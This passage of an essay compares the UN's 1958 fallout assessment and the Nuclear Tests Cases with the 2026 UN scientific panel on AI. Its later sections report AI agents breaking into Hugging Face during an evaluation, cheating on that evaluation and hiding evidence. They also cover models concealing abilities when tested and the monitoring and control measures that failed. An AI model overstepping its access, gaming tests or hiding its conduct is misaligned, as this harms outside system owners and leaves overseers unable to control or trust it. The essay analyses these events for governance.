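The government explained that the earlier assessments had treated each series of tests separately and compared the effects with natural radiation and ordinary rates of death and disability. It now wanted to add up the effects of all the tests and count the possible victims. Neither method is mistaken, and they differ in the same way as the individual risks and worldwide totals of 1958. Australia changed methods after the public had turned strongly against the tests. Judge Gros, who was French, later objected that Australia had approved and taken part in British and American atmospheric testing and could not now call the same conduct unlawful.

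Australia also argued that fallout was landing on its territory without its consent, and it claimed the right to decide for itself whether its people would be exposed to artificial radiation. This argument did not depend on the size of the dose, so even a harmless deposit would be a violation. It therefore avoids the dispute about low doses, but it is hard to limit, since factories and power stations also send small amounts of pollution across borders.

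### The order and the judgment

The International Court of Justice made an interim order in the *Nuclear Tests Case (Australia v. France)* (1973) on 22 June 1973, by 8 votes to 6. The judges found that the information before them, including UNSCEAR's reports from 1958 to 1972, "does not exclude the possibility" that Australia might prove irreparable damage, which was enough for a temporary measure. They did not find that the fallout had harmed anyone. They told France to avoid tests that deposited fallout on Australian territory, and told both governments not to aggravate the dispute. They gave no interim protection to Australia's other claims, such as the freedom of ships and aircraft on the high seas. The International Court of Justice (1973) dealt with New Zealand's request on the same day.

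The uncertainty the American delegate had stressed in 1958 was now a reason to tell a government to stop. At a full trial, it would have been less useful to Australia, which would have had to prove damage or persuade the judges that fallout is unlawful even if it does no damage.

France disregarded the order and tested again in the summers of 1973 and 1974. But in June 1974 the French president's office announced that France would be ready to move its tests underground after that summer's series, and the president and his ministers later repeated this in public. On 20 December, in the International Court of Justice's *Nuclear Tests Case (Australia v. France)* (1974), nine of the fifteen judges held that these statements legally bound France, so Australia had got what it wanted and there was no longer a dispute to decide.

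So the court never ruled on whether atmospheric tests were lawful, and never tested the Asian-African lawyers' 1964 conclusion. Sture Petrén, a judge in the majority, doubted that the court would have upheld it, since he found no customary rule against tests that spread fallout to other countries. The lawsuits probably put some pressure on France to stop atmospheric testing, but so did years of protests around the Pacific, and French engineers were by then ready to test underground. When France began a new underground series in 1995, New Zealand tried to reopen its case. The court refused because the 1974 judgment covered only atmospheric tests.

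### Testing policy since the Cold War

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 would ban all nuclear explosions, including underground ones, but it cannot come into force until 44 named countries have ratified it. At the end of 2025 it still lacked ratifications from nine of them, including the United States, China and Russia, which had withdrawn its ratification in 2023. India and Pakistan conducted underground tests in 1998, and North Korea conducted six between 2006 and 2017.

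In October 2025 President Trump announced that he had ordered tests of American nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. His energy secretary, Chris Wright, said a few days later that the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions. In November Vladimir Putin asked his officials for proposals on possible preparations for Russian tests. Even a full underground explosion by either country would be lawful under the 1963 treaty if no debris crossed the border, though it would seriously damage the informal halt in testing.

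### A new scientific panel

On 24 December 2024 the General Assembly created another scientific body on nuclear weapons, this time to study their use in war. According to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*, the members are to examine the physical effects and social consequences of a nuclear war on a local, regional and planetary scale, over the days, weeks and decades that follow. Their work covers radiation, climate, public health, farming and the world economy. The United Nations says its last comparable study dates from 1988.

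New Zealand and Ireland sponsored the resolution as part of a coalition of 48 countries, according to *Sébastien Philippe at the United Nations*, from Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security. France, Russia and Britain cast the only votes against it. The disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, in *New UN panel will study the effects of nuclear war*, lists the United States, India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea among the countries that abstained, while China voted in favour. France and Britain reportedly tried and failed to persuade other NATO members to vote no. Most nuclear-armed states did not support the new panel at its creation, whereas all three nuclear powers of 1955 had taken seats on UNSCEAR.

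Its members also differ in standing from UNSCEAR's, whom governments appointed. The UN General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to select volunteers for their scientific expertise, while ensuring impartiality and a balance of regions and sexes. Governments had nominated some of the 21 he chose. The Assembly asked the members for a comprehensive report with "key conclusions" and a list of areas that need more research.

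The panel started work in 2025. According to Jiji Press' *UN Nuclear war panel launched with Hibakusha as deputy chair*, it has seven working groups, which review existing papers and other research, and it meets every three months. Human Rights Now's *Report on the Side Event to the NPT Review Conference* (2026) records a consultation on the panel's work with governments, scientists and campaigners in New York on 30 April 2026, during a review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The panel's report is due in 2027.

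Some of those involved have already said what they expect the science to show. The panel's deputy chair, Masao Tomonaga, who survived the bombing of Nagasaki, told Jiji Press and other reporters that he hoped to influence the nuclear states by showing that a nuclear war would annihilate the human race. In May 2026, the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (2026) said it wanted the findings to reach the public as well as governments, and to explain why nobody could win a nuclear war. Both may be right, and the likely harm from a nuclear war is far less open to dispute than the harm from a few millirem of fallout. But human extinction is a much stronger claim than mass death, and the panel has yet to publish its findings. Governments that voted against the panel could use these remarks to argue that its members had made up their minds in advance.

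## What the case offers international assessments of artificial intelligence

The General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025, eight months after it created the panel on nuclear war. The AI panel's task is much like UNSCEAR's in 1958. A few countries produce most of the hazard, many others are exposed to it, and the scientists have to describe it without telling governments what to do. But AI differs from fallout in ways that limit how much the panel can learn from the earlier case.

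### The UN's AI panel

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members from every region, including two each from the United States and China. It first met on 3 March 2026 and published a preliminary report on 1 July. In that report, the panel (2026) calls itself "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive", a phrase familiar from UN climate assessments. Its job is to document evidence, consensus and disagreement. António Guterres told the members that their work was scientific, unlike the policy-oriented work of an earlier UN advisory body (United Nations, *Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*). The General Assembly also restricted the panel to non-military AI, whereas UNSCEAR was created because of weapons tests.

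The web page for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* lists seven subjects, from the economy to child safety. According to the page, the report's central warning is that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities.

The AI panel comes close to giving advice in some passages. Its members write that a balanced approach to governance would combine binding laws with voluntary codes, and that a UN platform for talks with AI developers is "one promising option". UNSCEAR was also willing to advise doctors and factory managers in 1958, but it clearly set aside the decision on whether to stop nuclear testing. It is harder to tell which decisions the AI panel is leaving to governments.

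The members serve in their personal capacities, whereas governments appointed UNSCEAR's members. The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI* describes them as independent of any government, institution or company. However, The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks* reports that one of them, Joëlle Barral, is an executive at Google DeepMind, a leading AI developer.

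Experts who serve in a personal capacity should find it easier to publish findings that a government dislikes, but the government can also ignore those findings more easily. After American and Soviet appointees had both voted for the 1958 report, their governments could not easily disown it. The American and Chinese governments have no such commitment to the AI report. Readers of the AI report also learn less about where the panel's members disagreed. The panel describes the report as a broad consensus that no member has to endorse in full, while UNSCEAR printed the drafts it rejected and the votes on them.

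The General Assembly created both the panel and a diplomatic forum, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where the panel must present its findings at every session. The first session took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026), from the Center on International Cooperation, lists the second for 3 and 4 May 2027 in New York. The second session's co-chairs must hold consultations to reach "common understandings" on priorities, in time for a review of the UN's Global Digital Compact that September. After Geneva, the first co-chairs reported that governments still disagreed about the "scope, priorities and institutional forms" of AI governance, whereas the nuclear powers already knew in August 1958 that they were going to negotiate about tests.

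### The AI Safety Report and other precedents

Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who co-chairs the UN panel, also leads the International AI Safety Report, a separate assessment that grew out of the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in England. The British government describes the purpose of the interim edition, the *International scientific report on the safety of advanced AI*, as a "science-based understanding" of that subject. A full report followed in January 2025 and another in 2026. Like the UN panel, the International AI Safety Report summarises research and leaves policy choices to governments.

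At a summit session in February 2026, Bengio pointed to the rapid rise of AI agents since the 2025 edition, according to Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026). These systems, which plan and act towards a goal with little supervision, could work for long periods, use credentials and the internet, and interact with one another. Within five months, agents did all of this in a serious incident.

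Writers on international AI assessments mostly compare them with institutions other than UNSCEAR. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke looks to climate and biodiversity assessments, which he thinks led to collective action when they balanced scientific credibility with political legitimacy. Finlay (2026), in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, cites the International Civil Aviation Organization, which gave airlines common safety rules, and CERN, the European physics laboratory. CERN differs from UNSCEAR in that its member states share instruments as well as findings. Finlay suggests linking the UN panel to the government institutes that test AI, which would give the panel access to measurements of a kind UNSCEAR could not make for itself.

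The best-known nuclear precedent in AI policy is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. In 2023 OpenAI's leaders suggested that superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, might eventually need something similar. The comparison below with the 1958 report is new and does not rest on such proposals.

### Who holds the evidence

Fallout came down on everyone, so anyone with the right instruments could measure it without permission from the people who had made the bombs. Citizens in Minnesota and St Louis did so.

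AI companies control much more of the evidence. According to the UN panel, developers largely design the safety tests for their own systems, and government experts mostly see the results that developers choose to share. Some methods of checking whether a model is being honest require access to its internal workings, which outsiders can get for a closed model only if the company allows it.

The contrast is only partial. Once a company releases a model, anyone can test it, and some companies let others download the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. UNSCEAR relied on governments for data and knew least about the doses near test sites, which the testing powers controlled. The closest equivalent to these sites in AI is a model that a company is still testing or using only internally.

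The panel warns that AI models may detect when they are being tested and conceal a dangerous ability. Even full access would not remove this difficulty, which fallout scientists never had because strontium-90 decays at the same rate whether or not anyone is measuring it.

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an internal evaluation. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* says that Hugging Face had reported the intrusion five days earlier. So an outsider saw the effect first, but the developer supplied the explanation. Unlike debris, which proved that an explosion was nuclear, a break-in does not by itself prove that an AI agent was responsible, or whose agent it was.

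### Dating the hazard

A nuclear test happens at a particular time and place, and governments could count tests and estimate their yields. It is much less clear what to count for AI. A company trains, adjusts and tests a model, perhaps uses it internally, and releases it. Other people then connect it to their own tools. Each step can change what the system does. The panel cites research in which prompting, the instructions people give a model, made the model 27 per cent more persuasive. The panel concludes that evaluators should examine the whole system in use, including its tools and users.

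The choice matters because a treaty that applied only to the public release of models would not have covered the agents in the Hugging Face incident, which were under evaluation.

AI measurements also go out of date much faster. The panel cites one study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems could complete doubled every four to seven months. If that rate continued, the length would grow by a factor of

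2^(months elapsed ÷ doubling time in months)

This gives the following increases:

- in the 4 months from the panel's first meeting to its preliminary report, 1.5 to 2 times
- in a year, the interval between its annual reports, 3 to 8 times
- in the 27 months from UNSCEAR's first session to its completed report, about 15 to 110 times

The rate may not continue, and it covers only one kind of ability. But a committee that took as long as UNSCEAR did could easily publish numbers for systems that nobody used any more. The panel addresses this by issuing short thematic briefs between annual reports. It released the first, on the Hugging Face incident, on 21 September 2026, two months after OpenAI's disclosure.

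UNSCEAR's 1958 figures became outdated as later tests added to the fallout. But its conclusion that ending the contamination would benefit health remained true, because it did not depend on the size of the dose. AI assessors could look for similar findings about the direction of an effect, which stay valid when the measurements change.

Such findings are harder to reach for AI. Fallout benefited no one, and any military value the tests had was outside UNSCEAR's subject. The AI panel has to assess benefits as well as risks. It reports that AI has helped screen more than 600,000 people in India for an eye disease caused by diabetes. A general finding that less AI is better for health would therefore be false, so a finding has to be about a particular harm.

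### What outsiders can detect

The 1963 treaty banned tests whose debris other countries could detect from afar. In AI, the closest equivalent to that debris is probably the physical inputs. The most advanced systems need large numbers of specialised chips, and according to the panel, at several stages of chip production a single supplier has at least 80 per cent of the world market. Large data centres also use a great deal of electricity and are hard to hide from satellites.

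But an observer who finds a data centre cannot easily tell whether its computers are training a dangerous new model or answering customers' questions. Negotiators had a similar problem with underground tests, which led to the dispute over inspections. Inspectors in a data centre might see commercial and military secrets, so governments would have much the same reason to keep them out.

Anyone can see that a company has released a model or published its weights, and the victims of an intrusion may notice it. Governments could therefore write rules about these events without sending inspectors abroad. These rules would not cover training or internal use, just as the 1963 treaty did not cover underground tests.

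Leaving out what is hard to detect would be more serious for AI. The nuclear explosions that were hardest to detect also spread the least fallout, but AI systems hidden from outsiders can still do harm. The agents that broke into Hugging Face, for example, came from an internal evaluation. A rule limited to what outsiders can easily see might miss some of the most capable systems.

Some governments want to go further. dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance* reports that 22 countries signed a declaration on 21 September that AI "must remain under human direction, insight and control". Guterres noted a call to explore creating an institution that could "enable verification" and convene states when AI systems crossed certain capability thresholds. To enable verification, its staff would need to know what they could verify. The Conference of Experts studied the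 same kind of question in 1958.

### A finding in the manner of 1958

The panel's brief on Hugging Face could supply an example. Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* quotes the brief's finding that the agents pursued an unassigned goal, cheating on the evaluation, and went to great lengths to hide the evidence. The panel also found failures in "network isolation, credential handling, monitoring, and response".

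In its press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI adds that stopping this incident does not guarantee that people can reliably control AI agents. The panel does not predict a severe loss of control, nor does it treat the uncertainty as evidence that the systems will stay controllable. UNSCEAR took a similar position on small doses of radiation.

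A conclusion modelled on the 1958 report's paragraph on nuclear tests might read as follows. The wording is invented, and the panel has not adopted it.

1. In 2026, AI agents under evaluation at one company gained unauthorised access to the systems of another. About 1,200 agents exchanged messages, and nearly 700 took part in the intrusion.
2. Such agents create new and largely unmeasured hazards for people who have no control over the evaluations.
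3. All steps that prevent AI agents from entering other people's computer systems without permission will reduce harm to those who own or depend on the systems.
4. These steps include stricter control of credentials, better monitoring and faster response to incidents, and also the cessation of evaluations from which agents can reach outside systems.
5. The choice and enforcement of these steps depend on national and international decisions that are outside the scope of a scientific assessment.

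Point 1 is a measurement, while point 2 goes somewhat beyond it. According to The Straits Times, Bengio wants the public discussion to separate what scientists know from what they can only "plausibly extrapolate". Numbering the points makes this separation easier, though the writers would still have to say how much evidence supports each one.

### What negotiators could do with it

Governments could accept this text without agreeing on whether AI might one day permanently escape human control. Point 3 would be true either way, just as people who disagreed about whether there was a threshold dose for leukaemia could agree that less fallout was better.

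Negotiators could also use the distinction in point 4, which concerns evaluations that agents can escape and does not call for an end to all evaluations. A company could continue to test its agents on computers with no outside connection. The 1958 report similarly distinguished contamination from test explosions. A drafter could use this distinction to prohibit evaluations that agents can escape, which most companies already have reason to avoid.

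A government whose systems had been breached could also cite the finding, as Australia cited UNSCEAR against France. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* mentions Australia's statement that an OpenAI agent breached a government health data portal, which may be such a case.

The text would not help much in estimating how often such incidents will happen. Nearly 700 agents out of 1,200 is about 58 per cent, but that is not the chance that an agent will break out of the next evaluation, because the agents were communicating with one another, which made this closer to one event than to 1,200 separate trials. AI researchers also have no unit like the rem for adding up exposures from different systems. UNSCEAR's ranges were very wide, but negotiators could see how they would change if testing continued.

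Negotiators also could not learn from the text whether a company had sealed off its computers. For that they would need a separate technical study of detection, and probably access to the company's records.

They would also have to consider that developers test agents partly to discover dangerous abilities before release. Stopping some evaluations might prevent one accident but leave people less prepared for another. The finding is only about the first effect, so a government would be mistaken to treat it as a complete argument for stopping.

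Even a careful finding could be disputed for its emphasis. *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* (Tucker, Dignum and Ericson, 2026) objects that the panel presented the incident mainly as a failure to align the model with its users' intentions. It argues that the incident was a failure of corporate oversight and that the panel neglected the company's liability. It also criticises the panel's lack of openness and its choice of this incident.

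The criticism is only partly fair. In its press release the panel called the neglect of basic cybersecurity the "default interpretation and immediate lesson", but it then described the agents' goals as the more serious concern. UNSCEAR's members disagreed similarly in 1958 over whether to name nuclear tests as the main source of contamination. People may agree on the facts, but the cause named first points them towards different responses, lawsuits and fines if it is a company's negligence, or research and new training methods if it is the agents' goals.

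### The American and Chinese dialogue

According to the panel, the United States has 75 per cent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and China has 15 per cent. An agreement on the most capable systems would therefore have little effect without both countries. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the two governments agreed in September 2026 to a dialogue, with a meeting by November.

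ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the White House's and the Chinese government's announcements of a dialogue on AI. The texts are nearly identical except for the dialogue's name. The White House called it the "Super Intelligence" dialogue, using President Trump's preferred name for AI, and the Chinese government called it the AI dialogue. Both governments promised to exchange views on risks and benefits and to set up a channel for communicating about incidents.

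On 11 November, the Russian state news agency Sputnik reported remarks by US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). He said the work had begun with setting up the dialogue, and that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Sputnik did not report whether the November exchange had taken place.

The incident channel also needs domestic rules. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first have to require their major AI companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on when to notify each other. He thought a likely trigger would be an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country. The domestic rule would have to come first because a government may have nothing to report until a company identifies its own agents. OpenAI's confirmation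 came five days after Hugging Face's report. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thought the summit's limited results might be close to the most the two countries could manage for now.

The published text on the dialogue includes no role for a scientific assessment. The UN panel presents its findings to a separate process, the Global Dialogue, and the panel's non-military mandate excludes some of the most dangerous cases. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution told VOA that the leaders of both countries should hear quickly about any incident that affected nuclear command systems.

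American and Chinese officials can still use the panel's work, and its brief on AI agents is directly relevant to the incidents they want to report to each other. But they can't learn from it which incidents the other side could hide.
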